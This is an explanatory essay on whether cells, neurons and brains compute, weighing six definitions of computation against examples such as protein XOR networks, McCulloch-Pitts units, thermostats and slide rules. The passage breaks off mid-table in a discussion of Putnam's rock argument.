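# Do cells, neurons and brains compute? How to judge the claim at each level of biology

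## What the question asks, and the ideas needed to answer it

Biological computation is the proposal that living things themselves compute, whether as networks of molecules, single cells, nerve cells or whole brains. In *Biological Computation*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2011) distinguishes it from two fields with similar names. Computational biology uses computers to solve biological problems, and biologically inspired computing borrows ideas from ant colonies and brains to write better software. Biological computation instead holds that the colonies and brains themselves compute. Alan Turing, John von Neumann and Norbert Wiener were already considering similar ideas in the 1940s and 1950s. Biologists now readily use the word "compute", although Mitchell found little agreement on what it means.

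Two papers show how widely the use of "compute" can vary. In *Contextual Computation by Competitive Protein Dimerization Networks*, Parres-Gold, Levine and colleagues (2025) studied proteins that stick together in pairs, called dimers. Each protein can pair with several others, so the proteins compete for partners, and adding more of one changes which pairs form across the network. In their simulations, a network of six such proteins produced a lot of an output pair when either of two input proteins was present, and little of it when both or neither were. Logicians call this function XOR, for "exclusive or", and the paper calls the network's behavior a computation. To see how it works, number the proteins 1 to 6 and let 1 and 2 be the inputs. With no input, 3 pairs with 4 and 5 pairs with 6. A single input binds either 3 or 4, and the other of those two binds 5. That frees 6 to pair with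 another copy of itself, and this pair is the output. With both inputs present, 3 and 4 are both bound, so 5 pairs with 6 again and the output drops.

Romain Brette, a theoretical neuroscientist, hesitates to use the word "compute" even for the brain. In *Brains as Computers*, Brette (2022) complains that neuroscientists rarely spell out what they mean by it, and he leaves open whether the brain computes in any sense. For example, he accepts that people can tell where a sound comes from, but it is unclear what someone adds by saying that the brain *computes* the position. They may mean that the brain goes through a series of small operations, which would need evidence. Or they may mean that some activity in the brain represents the position, in which case somebody has to explain what "represents" means.

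Six proteins compute according to one paper, and eighty billion neurons don't according to the other, but the two papers need not disagree about any fact because they use the word differently. Parres-Gold and colleagues use "computation" for the quantitative relationship between the concentrations of the inputs and the concentration of an output pair, and Brette could accept every curve they plot. In a podcast interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 235 Romain Brette* (2026), he explained that he thinks computation requires symbols that stay as they are until something rewrites them, like figures on paper. A neuron's voltage never stops fluctuating, so he doesn't count it as such a symbol. The protein network fails this standard too, while the brain easily meets the one Parres-Gold and colleagues use, since its output plainly depends on its input.

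The disagreement still matters, because someone who hears that a brain computes will probably look for codes, stored symbols and sequences of steps. If the speaker only meant that outputs depend on inputs, that search may be a waste of time.

### Functions, algorithms and machines

A *function*, in the mathematical sense, pairs every possible input with exactly one output. For example, the parity function takes a string of 0s and 1s and outputs 1 if the number of 1s is odd, and 0 otherwise. So 1011 gives 1 and 1001 gives 0. For strings of two digits, parity is the same as XOR. A function doesn't specify a method for finding the output.

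An *algorithm* is a recipe for getting a function's outputs from its inputs. Logicians in the 1930s called this an "effective method", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) lists four conditions for one. The method consists of a finite number of exact instructions. If carried out without error, it produces the result in a finite number of steps. A human could in principle follow it with only paper and pencil, and following it takes no insight or ingenuity. To find a string's parity, for example, a person can write 0 in the margin, read the string from left to right, and switch the mark between 0 and 1 at every 1. On 1011, the mark changes to 1, stays at 1, changes to 0 and ends at 1, which is the answer. Crossing out the 1s two at a time and looking for a leftover also works, so one function can have several algorithms.

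On Brette's account, many things that follow laws are not algorithms. An astronomer can calculate a planet's orbit step by step, but the planet moves according to a law without going through those steps.

The margin method needs so little memory that a very simple machine, called a *finite automaton*, can carry it out. A finite automaton has a fixed, finite number of states. It reads its input one symbol at a time, and its next state depends only on its current state and the symbol it has just read. Two states are enough for parity, "even so far" and "odd so far". Reading a 1 switches the automaton from one state to the other, and reading a 0 leaves the state unchanged.

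Internal states matter a good deal when the question is about brains. *What do we mean when we say the brain computes?*, a blog post by an experimental neuroscientist, asks how thinking could be the transformation of an input into an output when a person can sit still in a dark room, with hardly any change in sensory input, and think about practically anything. A commenter replied that both brains and computers map an input *and an internal state* to an output and a new state, as an automaton does, so they can do complicated things while their input stays constant. The neuroscientist accepted this but pointed out that it removes the paradox without explaining how anyone thinks.

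No finite automaton can check, for strings of every length, whether a string contains equal numbers of 0s and 1s, because it has only finitely many states. A machine with 100 states, for example, could be started afresh on each of 101 strings, from a single 0 up to 101 zeros. Since there are more strings than states, at least two of the strings must leave the machine in the same state. If these are the strings of 30 and 50 zeros, the machine will give the same answer for both when 30 ones follow. But only the first then has equal numbers of 0s and 1s, so the machine must be wrong about one of them.

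A *Turing machine* gets round this by adding a tape of unlimited length. A head scans one cell of the tape at a time, and the current state and the scanned symbol determine what the head writes, which way it moves and what the next state is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives an example that prints two symbols alternately for ever. In state 1 the machine writes the first symbol, moves right and enters state 2. In state 2 it writes the second symbol, moves right and returns to state 1. A slightly bigger machine can compare the number of 0s with the number of 1s, using the tape as memory. It crosses off a 0, travels along the tape to find a 1, crosses that off too, and repeats until one kind runs out.

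Turing also described a universal machine, which can read a description of any other Turing machine from its tape and do whatever that machine would do. It is the ancestor of the programmable computer. Below, "universal computer" means a system that can simulate any Turing machine in this way, given enough time and memory.

The *Church-Turing thesis*, in Turing's version, is the claim that if there is an effective method for getting the values of a function, then a Turing machine can compute that function. Long division has a pencil-and-paper method, so some Turing machine can do it. Nobody can prove the thesis as a theorem, because "takes no ingenuity" isn't a mathematical notion. Part of the case for it is that Turing and the logician Alonzo Church started from very different definitions and arrived at exactly the same set of functions.

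In 1936 a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living, and the thesis concerns what such a person can do by rote. It does not imply that every physical process computes or that the brain must be a Turing machine, though people often stretch it to make these claims.

### A neuron reduced to arithmetic

In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts used logic to model nerve cells. *The ACE Brain* (Zanin and Papo, 2016) describes the McCulloch-Pitts neuron as having several inputs that either excite or inhibit it, a threshold for firing, and one output that can branch to many other units. The paper traces the comparison of brains with computers to this model, with the neuron as the basic switch.

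In the modern notation, each input *x* is 0 or 1 and has a weight *w*. The unit multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the sum reaches the threshold θ and 0 otherwise. If a unit has two inputs, each with weight 1, the sum is the number of inputs that are 1. With a threshold of 2, the unit outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, which is the function AND. With a threshold of 1, it outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, which is OR.

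XOR is out of reach, and no choice of weights will help. A single unit that produced XOR would have to satisfy four inequalities:

- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so 0 < θ.
- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so w₁ ≥ θ.
- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so w₂ ≥ θ.
- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ < θ.

Adding the two middle lines gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ. Since θ is positive, 2θ is larger than θ, so w₁ + w₂ is also larger than θ. But the last line requires w₁ + w₂ to be smaller than θ. The conditions conflict because each input alone has to be enough to fire the unit, which makes the two together more than enough.

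Three units in two layers can compute XOR. One unit computes OR and another computes AND, both from the same two inputs. A third unit, with threshold 1, receives the OR signal with weight 1 and the AND signal with weight −1.

| x₁ | x₂ | OR unit | AND unit | Sum at third unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

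(In the 1943 model an active inhibitory input simply vetoed firing, whatever the other inputs were doing. In this network a veto gives the same answers as the weight of −1.)

Such networks can produce any logical function if they have enough units and their connections can be chosen freely, although what that implies about actual brains is a separate dispute. The XOR proof is about the model threshold unit, and its limit may not apply to real neurons, whose branches can do some processing of their own. XOR is a useful test case in this field because a system that produces it, like the six proteins, is doing something that one weighted sum and one threshold cannot.

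### The biology, from proteins to brain regions

A *protein* is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines which other molecules it sticks to. Cells build proteins by following instructions in their genes, which are stretches of DNA, and they read these instructions three chemical letters at a time. The letters CGA, for instance, specify the amino acid arginine. Agüera y Arcas concludes in *Is Life a Form of Computation?* that DNA is literally a program and that each ribosome, the molecular machine that assembles the chain, is a tiny computer. Brette regards the term "genetic program" as a source of confusion, so the disagreement over words starts at the lowest level of biology.

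A cell uses only some of its genes at a time. *Gene regulation* is the control of which genes are active, and how strongly. Much of it depends on transcription factors, proteins that bind to DNA and turn nearby genes up or down. Many of these work in pairs, and a change in the mix of pairs changes the activity of the genes, which is why the pairing networks of Parres-Gold and colleagues matter. In developing white blood cells, for example, two families of pairing proteins help determine whether a cell joins the innate or the adaptive branch of the immune system.

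The *cell* is the membrane-bound unit where all this happens. A bacterium is a single cell, and a human body has tens of trillions of them. A cell replaces its materials over time, yet a neuron can keep its shape for a lifetime. In the interview, Brette said that half the protein in the mouse hippocampus, a brain area important for memory, is replaced in about a week.

A *neuron* is a cell specialised for fast signalling. Like other cells, it maintains a difference in electrical charge between its inside and its outside, the *membrane voltage*, which is about −70 millivolts in a resting neuron. The voltage changes when ion channels, proteins that form pores in the membrane, open and let charged atoms through. Neurons mostly affect one another at *synapses*, contact points where one cell releases a chemical that opens channels in the next, raising or lowering its voltage. Many of a neuron's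 incoming synapses are on its *dendrites*, the branches that receive signals. If the voltage rises past a threshold, the neuron fires a *spike*, a brief electrical pulse that travels down its output fibre to the synapses at the far end.

*What do we mean when we say the brain computes?* estimates that the human brain has about 80 billion neurons, each with some 10,000 synapses. A spike lasts about a millisecond, and a neuron adds up its inputs over about ten milliseconds, while lasting changes in synaptic strength can take seconds or minutes. In their model neuron, McCulloch and Pitts kept the threshold and the all-or-nothing spike but left out nearly everything else, including the shape of the dendrites and the chemistry of the synapse.

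A *circuit* is a set of neurons whose connections let them do a job together, such as producing a rhythm or detecting movement. It may have a few cells or many thousands. A *brain region* is a larger area of tissue with millions of neurons or more, such as the auditory cortex, which is important for hearing.

### Marr's three levels of description

David Marr, who studied vision, argued in the 1970s and early 1980s that a full account of an information-processing system needs three descriptions: what it computes and why, what procedure it uses, and what physical parts carry out that procedure. For XOR, the table of inputs and outputs describes what the system computes. One procedure is to work out OR and AND, then answer yes if OR is true and AND is false. Another is to check whether the first input is on without the second, then whether the second is on without the first, and answer yes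 if either is true. Transistors, neurons or a clerk with a pencil could carry out either procedure.

*The computational capabilities of many-to-many protein interaction networks* (Klumpe, Garcia-Ojalvo and colleagues, 2023) applies the same scheme to molecules, under the names function, algorithm and physical medium. The first two are described without reference to the medium, but the medium affects which functions and algorithms are feasible. For example, proteins are in limited supply, and a molecule bound in one pair isn't available for another. Adding one protein can therefore change the amounts of pairs that don't contain it. Artificial neural networks don't have this constraint, because a unit can send its output to any number of others without using it up.

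Marr's scheme also helps locate the disagreement between Brette and the protein biologists. For the six-protein network, the *what* and the parts are clear, but the procedure is less so. The account in which protein 3 is out of play and 4 binds 5 traces influences through the network, although it sounds like a sequence of steps. The model calculates only the concentrations at which the network settles. Anyone who thinks computing means following a procedure will object to calling this computation, while anyone who requires only a reliable relation between input and output will see no problem.

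Marr's levels are different descriptions of the same system, not levels of size. A protein network and a brain region can each be described by what it computes, perhaps by the procedure it uses, and by its physical parts. A neuron's parts include ion channels, and a region's include neurons, which may or may not compute something themselves. So if a region computes, it doesn't follow that its cells do, and a brain full of computing cells might conceivably not compute anything as a whole. Brette, in *‘The Brain, In Theory,’ an excerpt*, quotes Marr himself as granting that the brain is a computer "in a sense", but adding that "to say this without qualification is misleading".

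### The order in which to judge the claim

The definition of computation has to come first, because different definitions can give different answers about the same network of proteins. Some require only that a system's physical states match the states of an abstract computation. Others require discrete symbols, representation, or a mechanism with the right kind of function.

The next step is to check that the computation is really in the system. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, the philosopher John Searle argued that, on the textbook definition of computation, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of moving molecules in it would match the program's structure. If the wall can pass a test for computation, we learn nothing about neurons when they pass it too.

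The claim then needs a separate judgment at each level of biology, because the quality of the evidence differs greatly between levels. An experimenter can give cells in a dish measured doses of a chemical and record the response, but nobody can set all the inputs to a human brain.

This report discusses the consequences last because less follows from accepting or denying that something computes than people tend to assume. Searle thought it obvious that a digital computer could simulate the brain, just as it can simulate the weather, but he denied that the brain intrinsically processes information.

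## Choosing a definition of computation

Most of what scientists and philosophers mean by "compute" falls under one of six definitions. They differ partly because people wanted to distinguish computing from different things. Shagrir (2022) gives an example in *The Nature of Physical Computation*. The logician Kurt Gödel wanted to distinguish computation from mathematical insight, so he described it as a procedure that works on the form of a formula and ignores its meaning. The neuroscientists Sejnowski, Koch and Churchland wanted to distinguish it from the brain's ordinary chemistry and electricity, and they wrote that a computational explanation refers to the information in the signals, so computation in their sense depends on meaning.

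### The six definitions

The *mapping definition* is the loosest. A physical system performs a computation if its states, or groups of its states, can be paired with the states of the computation so that whenever the computation goes from state s₁ to state s₂, the system goes from a physical state paired with s₁ to one paired with s₂. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* illustrates this with a rock warming in the morning sun. Its temperature rises from T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If T and T+2 are paired with 0, and T+1 and T+3 with 1, the rock runs through 0, 1, 0, 1. A NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, produces the same sequence if it takes its own output as its next input. The definition goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who in the 1960s wanted to describe mental states without specifying what a mind is made of, as Williams explains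 in *Two senses of medium independence*. Putnam later argued, as Searle did, that such pairings are far too easy to find.

Under the *causal definition*, the pairing must also hold for inputs and states that never occurred, usually because each physical state causes the next one. The rock fails as a NOT gate under this definition because the sun heats it, and a rock at temperature T in the evening won't go on to T+1. The philosopher David Chalmers, who defends a version of this definition, adds that separate parts of the computation must match separate parts of the system. He accepts that everything computes something, since everything has some causal structure, but a rock can't compute whatever an observer likes. Most biologists mean something close to the causal definition when they say a cell computes an output from its inputs, and Parres-Gold and colleagues used the word in much this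 way for their protein network.

Under the *representational definition*, which philosophers call the semantic view, a system computes only if the states it works on stand for something. The philosopher Jerry Fodor's slogan for this was "no computation without representation". He used it to separate an adding machine from the solar system, which an astronomer can describe with functions but which contains no representations. Shagrir defends a version with three conditions. The system must implement some formal structure, some of its physical quantities must represent things, and its workings must mirror relations among the things represented. Suppose a robot's internal states for "three steps east" and "one step west" together produce its state for "two steps east". The change inside the robot then mirrors how positions combine in the world. Shagrir adopts the definition mainly because it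 distinguishes laptops and brains from stomachs, hurricanes and rocks.

Gualtiero Piccinini, also a philosopher, developed the *mechanistic definition* to draw a similar line without mentioning representation. In the version that *Review of Physical Computation* quotes from his 2015 book, a computing system is a mechanism whose function is to manipulate medium-independent vehicles according to a rule. Most of those words have a technical meaning:

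- A *mechanism* is a set of organised parts that together produce what the whole does.
- A *function* is a regular contribution to some goal of an organism, such as survival. Hearts have functions and so do corkscrews, because people use them, but hurricanes don't.
- A *vehicle* is a variable whose values can enter the system, change inside it and leave.
- A *rule* is any map from inputs, and possibly internal states, to outputs. The system need not contain a statement of it.
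- A vehicle is *medium-independent* if the rule depends on relations among variables and not on the particular physical stuff that carries them.

Williams explains the last idea with an example from the philosopher John Haugeland. Two people in neighbouring penthouses could play chess with 32 radio-controlled helicopters as pieces and 64 rooftops as squares, and it would still be chess. Billiards, by contrast, depends on the size, shape and texture of the balls and table.

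Having a function also makes it possible for a system to compute wrongly. If a faulty calculator gives 5 for 2 + 2, it has correctly computed some other mathematical function under the causal definition, but under the mechanistic definition it has failed to do its job, as people would ordinarily say.

Under the *digital definition*, a system computes only if it manipulates strings of discrete symbols step by step. The order of symbols in a string matters, as it does in 12 and 21. Piccinini defended a version of this definition in *Computing Mechanisms* (2007) and later widened his account to include analog machines. Brette's demand for stable symbols is similar. Keeping symbols discrete takes some engineering. When a memory cell in a laptop switches from 0 to 1, its voltage passes through every value in between, so designers have to time the circuit to keep these values from affecting anything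 else. The advantage of using such symbols is that the theorems of computer science, which are mostly about strings, apply directly to the machine.

Finally, some people count something as computing only if it is a *universal computer*, meaning it can simulate any Turing machine. Maley (2022), in *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer*, attributes a requirement like this to Richards and Lillicrap, and a programmability requirement to Brette. He rejects both because analog computers can lack these features and still compute. A basic pocket calculator is another counterexample, since it only does arithmetic. According to Piccinini, programmability isn't enough for computing either. An automatic loom can follow a program, but it performs the same operations whatever thread is in it, or with no thread at all.

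The six definitions do not form a single scale from loose to strict, on which passing one means passing all the looser ones. Some are related in this way. The causal definition is a stricter version of the mapping definition, and an ordinary universal computer is a digital system with extra abilities. But the mechanistic definition does not require representation, so a machine that manipulates meaningless symbols can pass it and fail the representational one. A system can also pass a representational definition and fail the mechanistic one, because a representational definition need not share the mechanistic requirement of medium-independence. Shagrir does require it, while Maley thinks that analog computers represent numbers and compute with them without being medium-independent.

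### What "analog" means

Maley (2020), in *Analog Computation and Representation*, argues that analog and digital computation differ in how they represent numbers, and that the usual view, which equates analog with continuous and digital with discrete, is wrong. An analog computer represents a number with a physical quantity whose size varies with the size of the number, while a digital computer represents the number's digits. For example, a digital computer typically stores 29, which is 11101 in binary, in five circuit elements at 5, 5, 5, 0 and 5 volts. In Maley's example, an electronic analog computer can use a single element at 29 volts. To add 6, the digital computer adds the digits column by column and carries, while the analog computer adds 6 volts.

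The quantity an analog computer uses doesn't have to vary smoothly. Some old analog computers had a part with rotating hands, like a clock's, that connected different voltages in turn. Its output jumped between discrete values, but the part was still analog because six volts stood for the number six.

Maley, in *Structural and Analog Representation*, requires only that the quantity rise, or fall, as the thing it represents rises, so the two don't have to be proportional. On a slide rule, for example, a number's distance from the start of the scale is proportional to the number's logarithm. If the scale runs from 1 to 10 over 10 centimetres, the mark for 2 is at 3.01 centimetres and the mark for 3 is at 4.77. To multiply 2 by 3, the user slides one scale along so that the second distance begins where the first ends. The distances add up to 7.78 centimetres, where the mark for 6 is.

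Not everyone follows Maley. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes analog computers as machines that work on variables that can be continuous, through operations such as integration, and Piccinini does much the same. For biology, Maley's definition has the advantage that nobody has to settle whether a signal is really continuous before asking what kind of computing it might be part of. A neuron's spikes are discrete events, but their rate can still rise with the loudness of a sound. (Maley thinks that the brain is probably an analog computer for reasons of this kind.)

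### Six objects, six definitions

| | Mapping | Causal | Representational | Mechanistic | Digital | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Yes | Yes, trivially | No | No | No | No |
| Thrown ball | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Stomach | Yes | Yes | No | Probably not | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | No | No |
| Slide rule | Yes | Yes | Yes, in use | Disputed | No | No |
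| Laptop | Yes | Yes | Yes, usually | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The rock does compute something under the causal definition, although it isn't a NOT gate. It gets warm when heated and cold when chilled, and it would have done so even on days when nobody tried, so it copies a one-digit input to a one-digit output. It could also meet the representational definition if anything that carries information counted as a representation, because a warm rock carries information about the sun. Most people who hold that definition want a stricter notion of representation, partly to avoid this result.

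The ball has a stronger claim to compute than the rock. Ignoring air resistance, a ball thrown from ground level at speed *v* and angle θ lands at a distance of *v*² sin(2θ)/*g*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 45 degrees, a ball thrown at 10 metres per second lands about 10 metres away, and one thrown at 20 metres per second lands about 41 metres away. The formula also holds for throws that nobody has made, so under the causal definition the ball computes the square of its launch speed. It fails the representational and mechanistic definitions because its speed doesn't represent anything and squaring isn't its function. Both of these verdicts might change if someone threw balls in order to calculate squares.

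The stomach's function is digestion, which depends on particular chemicals. Piccinini also considered a digital theory of digestion, with bites of food as the symbols. The theory works badly because bites come in indefinitely many shapes and compositions, and the body starts by chewing and mixing them, which destroys their order. The table has "probably not" in the mechanistic column because of an objection by Shagrir. Suppose that some abstract property of the stomach's activity, such as a point of equilibrium, helps to keep the animal alive. The stomach might then have the function of processing a medium-independent variable, but few people would call it a computer for that reason. Nobody has shown that the stomach has such a function, but Shagrir is right that Piccinini's account of functions doesn't clearly exclude it.

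The thermostat in the table is the old mechanical kind, in which a metal strip bends as the room warms and breaks the heater's circuit. The strip bends more as the temperature rises, which fits Maley's description of analog representation, and the switch responds only to the bend. On similar grounds, Maley counts a moth as computing when its ear fires faster for louder bat calls and its nervous system uses the firing rate to choose an escape. But Shagrir also holds that a representation must be capable of being wrong. A candle held under the strip in a cold room will switch the heater off. Someone who thinks the strip has then misrepresented the room's temperature can call the thermostat a computer, but someone who thinks it has merely reacted to the candle can't, because on that view the strip represents nothing.

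The dispute in the mechanistic column is about what the thermostat is for. *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation* (Maley, 2023) discusses a similar device, the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. Piccinini and Sonya Bahar classed the governor as a control device that doesn't compute, partly because it never converts its signals into an internal medium used only for computing. Maley replies that the official definition contains no such condition. The governor's rule depends only on speeds and angles, not on color, temperature or chemical composition. In the digital column, one could describe the thermostat as a single logic gate, since its output is either on or off. Piccinini treats lone gates as borderline cases, and a single gate does far less than manipulate strings.

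A slide rule doesn't meet Piccinini's 2007 definition, which covered only strings of digits, but it meets his later one if analog computing is medium-independent. Maley denies that it is, because in a mechanical analog computer the rotation of a wheel represents the variable, so a description that leaves out the physical quantity also leaves out the representation. Piccinini's defenders can answer that a slide rule and a circuit that adds voltages can both multiply by adding logarithms, so something carries over from one medium to the other. That seems right, although it doesn't follow that everything important about an analog machine carries over. A smaller worry is that a slide rule does nothing until someone moves it, so the computing system may be the rule and its user together.

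The laptop satisfies every definition, with two small qualifications. It is universal only if we ignore its finite memory, as is usual. Under a strict representational definition, it also doesn't count as computing when it sorts meaningless strings.

### Does computation need representation?

In *Does Computation Require Representation?*, Piccinini argues against the representational definition by pointing out that a digital computer can alphabetize meaningless strings of letters, and that a Turing machine can manipulate meaningless symbols in meaningless ways. Computer scientists treat both as computations. If they are right, computation doesn't require symbols to stand for anything.

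Maley and Shagrir accept that such machines implement what mathematicians call a computable function, but they deny that the machines are computing. Maley argues from history that human computers always worked out the value of *something*, and that a clerk who rearranged meaningless marks according to a rule wouldn't have been computing anything. He also argues that some of Piccinini's supposed counterexamples do involve representation. A compiler, for instance, translates a program into instructions for a particular kind of processor, and it wouldn't be a compiler if its input and output didn't represent instructions.

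This seems to be largely a disagreement about which use of the word to keep. A harder case for Piccinini is Maley's example of the differential gear, which lets a car's left and right wheels turn at different speeds in a corner. Engineers also put these gears into mechanical analog computers to do arithmetic. The same part obeys the same rule in both machines, but it seems to compute only in the second. For Maley, the difference is that the rotation represents a number there. Piccinini could reply that the gear has different functions in the two machines, since in a car it has to deliver enough force to move the wheels, whereas in the computer only the amount of rotation matters. That reply is reasonable, but it makes whether the gear computes depend almost entirely on what counts as its function.

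Shagrir's main argument uses an electronic gate with two inputs and three voltage ranges: low, medium and high. Two high inputs give a high output, two low inputs give a low output, and any other combination gives a medium one. If low and medium count as 0 and high counts as 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the gate computes AND. If low counts as 0 and medium and high count as 1, the output is 1 unless both inputs are 0, so the gate computes OR. Both readings are regular and hold for untried inputs, so the causal definition doesn't determine which one is correct. Shagrir thinks that what the voltages represent determines which function the gate computes for a given task.

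Mechanistic philosophers such as Piccinini hold instead that the organisation of a machine's components privileges one way of grouping voltages. If the next component responds the same way to low and medium voltages, the gate is working as an AND gate, and we don't need to know what the voltages mean to say so. This works well for a gate inside a larger machine, but it is less helpful for a gene circuit that a biologist has isolated in a dish, where nothing may be responding to the output. In that case, the biologist may do best to report the measured curve and acknowledge that the circuit could serve as either gate.

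In *Physical Computation*, a review of Piccinini's book, Rescorla takes a position between the two camps. He thinks it implausible that all computing requires representation, but he also thinks Piccinini underrates representation. A machine can add numbers only if its states represent numbers, and adding numbers is often why someone built it. Vision psychologists likewise describe how the visual system turns patterns of light into estimates of shape and size, which represent things outside the head.

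The representational definition has its own problem, because there is no generally accepted theory of what makes a physical state stand for something. Shagrir allows different kinds of content in different systems, with users supplying it for laptops and something else supplying it for brains. This is sensible, but it means a biologist who adopts the definition has to argue for a representation in each case.

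### Does "medium-independent" exclude enough?

The mechanistic definition avoids that problem and faces another. Maley argues that Piccinini can understand medium-independence in two ways and that both fail.

Suppose first that scientists work out what rule a system follows, then call its vehicles medium-independent if the rule depends on only some of their physical properties. Neurons pass this test, since to a good approximation their firing depends on voltage and not color. A door lock also passes. Its input is the pattern of heights along a key, and its output is locked or unlocked. The key's material, color and temperature make no difference if the key is stiff enough. The lock is also a mechanism with a function. Maley concludes that locks compute under this definition, as do lawn sprinklers, torque wrenches and bicycle gears.

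Medium-independence might instead come from how someone has defined the rule. The function AND is defined on 0s and 1s, not on anything physical, so a chip that engineers built to carry out AND follows a medium-independent rule. This works for laptops, but nobody defined a rule for neurons to carry out. A neuroscientist can stipulate that a neuron follows an abstract rule, but this assumes what a definition of computation was supposed to help find out.

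Piccinini and Bahar offered evidence that spikes are medium-independent. Spike trains look similar whether they come from the eye or the ear, and a silicon circuit can produce them too. Maley thinks neither point supports the claim. The first is about what causes the spikes, while medium-independence is about which properties of the spikes matter to the system that receives them. The second shows only that people can build the same thing in different ways, which is also true of corkscrews. A corkscrew can be a lever or a spiral with a handle, but it always has to remove a cork, so it isn't medium-independent in the way chess is.

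Williams distinguishes two meanings of "medium-independent". It can describe a formal description, such as a program, that mentions no physical system, or an account of a real mechanism that leaves out some physical detail. Piccinini's definition uses the second meaning, so he doesn't need neurons to come with a formal definition. Scientists can find out which details matter by changing them. This deals reasonably well with the charge of assuming the answer, but it raises the problem of the lock again.

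One could accept that a lock performs a trivial computation. Piccinini had already conceded in 2007 that many things can be described as single logic gates, but he thought this did little harm because a heap of gates isn't yet a computing mechanism of any interest. The gates must produce outputs of the same kind as their inputs, so that one can feed another, and someone or something has to connect, power and synchronise them. Locks fail the first condition, since a turned bolt can't serve as the key to the next lock. Neurons come much closer to meeting it, because one neuron's spikes affect the next neuron, which may then spike too. So Maley is right that medium-independence alone can't separate nervous systems from locks, but the definition becomes more useful when one also asks whether the parts can be chained together.

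*The Case Against Medium Independence* (2024) raises a different objection. It argues that a medium-independent scheme is never the most efficient one, because it leaves some of a physical system's capacity for processing information unused. Brains are under severe pressure to save energy, so evolution should have favored schemes that use whatever their particular materials offer, rather than medium-independent ones. This is a good reason to expect that copying a brain's abilities in silicon would be hard or inefficient, but a weaker reason to deny that the same computation could run there at all, since a computation can be possible in two media and much more efficient in one. Rescorla's doubt is more practical. He finds that scientists who study perception and movement make little use of descriptions that are both medium-independent and free of representation, and he sees no reason why they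 should start.

### A definition without an abstract algorithm

All six definitions compare a physical system with something abstract, such as a function, a rule or a program. Witte (2026), in *Computation as Organisation*, proposes to drop the comparison. On this view a system computes insofar as it maintains certain relations among its parts, or restores them after a disturbance, and those relations limit what it can do next. In symbols, let R be the system's state, G the constraints on how it can change, and E the energy that keeps the constraints in place. The state changes according to

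R(t + Δt) = Φ(R(t); G, E),

where Φ is just whatever the physics does. The system computes if the important relations I survive the change, so that I(R(t + Δt)) ≈ I(R(t)).

Witte's example is *Dictyostelium*, a soil amoeba that crawls toward higher concentrations of certain chemicals. The amoeba can respond when the share of active receptors differs by as little as 0.026% along its length, or two or three receptors at its edge. The relation that persists is the link between this difference and the direction of crawling. It holds over a ten-thousandfold range of concentrations if the difference is large enough. Where the chemical is so concentrated that nearly all the receptors are active, the difference disappears, the amoeba loses its sense of direction, and the computation, in Witte's terms, ends.

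Experimenters can apply Witte's definition by disturbing a system and seeing what recovers. It also suits living things, which have to keep rebuilding themselves to keep functioning. But it has serious drawbacks. Witte defines error as the loss of organisation rather than as a wrong output, so a robust calculator that always gave 5 for 2 + 2 would make no error as long as it kept working. There is also no obvious way to compare what two systems can compute, and Witte concedes that the connection to Turing's results still needs to be worked out. The proposal includes no rule for where one organised system stops and another begins. It also seems to count a candle flame that re-forms after a draught as computing, which is strange for a definition meant to exclude mere physical change, though Witte does accept that non-living systems may compute for a time. It may be better to treat the proposal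 as a theory of how living systems stay organised, which is worth having whether or not one calls it computation.

### Which definition to use

The causal definition is usually enough for modelling a pathway in a cell. The biologist wants to know the pathway's output for a given input, including untested ones, and can find this out without deciding whether a protein's concentration represents anything. The main danger is that readers will take "compute" to mean more than the experiment showed, so it helps to state the function and the range of inputs over which it holds. The mapping definition is too weak even for this, because you can't predict anything from a match with a single recorded sequence.

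Comparing computing power requires the digital definition. Computer scientists rank finite automata below Turing machines because they can do less with strings. For example, a finite automaton can't check whether a string of any length has equal numbers of 0s and 1s, as a Turing machine can. To apply this ranking to a cell, a researcher first has to identify the cell's symbols and memory. A claim that the cell could run any program has to be judged against the universal computer, and the evidence has to include some way of supplying the program. Analog devices don't fit into the ranking directly, although a digital computer can approximate what they do.

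Arguments about minds need more care, because people tend to switch between the representational and mechanistic definitions when making them. Someone who argues that thinking is computation because thoughts are *about* things needs evidence of representation, and showing that neurons follow medium-independent rules doesn't provide it. The argument that a silicon copy of a brain would think requires evidence of medium-independence. Finding representations in the brain isn't enough, since they might depend on the tissue that carries them.

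## Checking that the computation is not read into the system

In 1988 Hilary Putnam, whose earlier work led to the mapping definition, offered a proof that every ordinary physical system runs every finite automaton that takes no input. If he was right, running such an automaton does not distinguish a neuron from any other ordinary physical system.

### How to make a rock run an automaton

In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) sets out Putnam's proof before replying to it. A small version of the proof uses a rock over four minutes. Putnam assumed that the rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because the radiation and gravity that reach it keep changing. We call the states the rock passes through in the first minute p₁, those in the second p₂, and so on up to p₄. We then choose an automaton, such as one that alternates forever between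 two states, A and B.

Over four steps this automaton goes through A, B, A, B. We can define a physical state *a* as being in p₁ or p₃, and a physical state *b* as being in p₂ or p₄, then pair *a* with A and *b* with B. The rock went from *a* to *b*, back to *a*, and then to *b* again, so under the mapping definition it ran the automaton.

The warming rock in the previous section produced its 0, 1, 0, 1 in this way. But nothing about the rock favours alternation. If *a* is p₁ and *b* is p₂, p₃ or p₄, then during the same four minutes the rock also ran an automaton that starts in A, moves to B and stays there.

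| Minute | Rock's state | Read as alternating | Read as switching once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p₁ | A | A |
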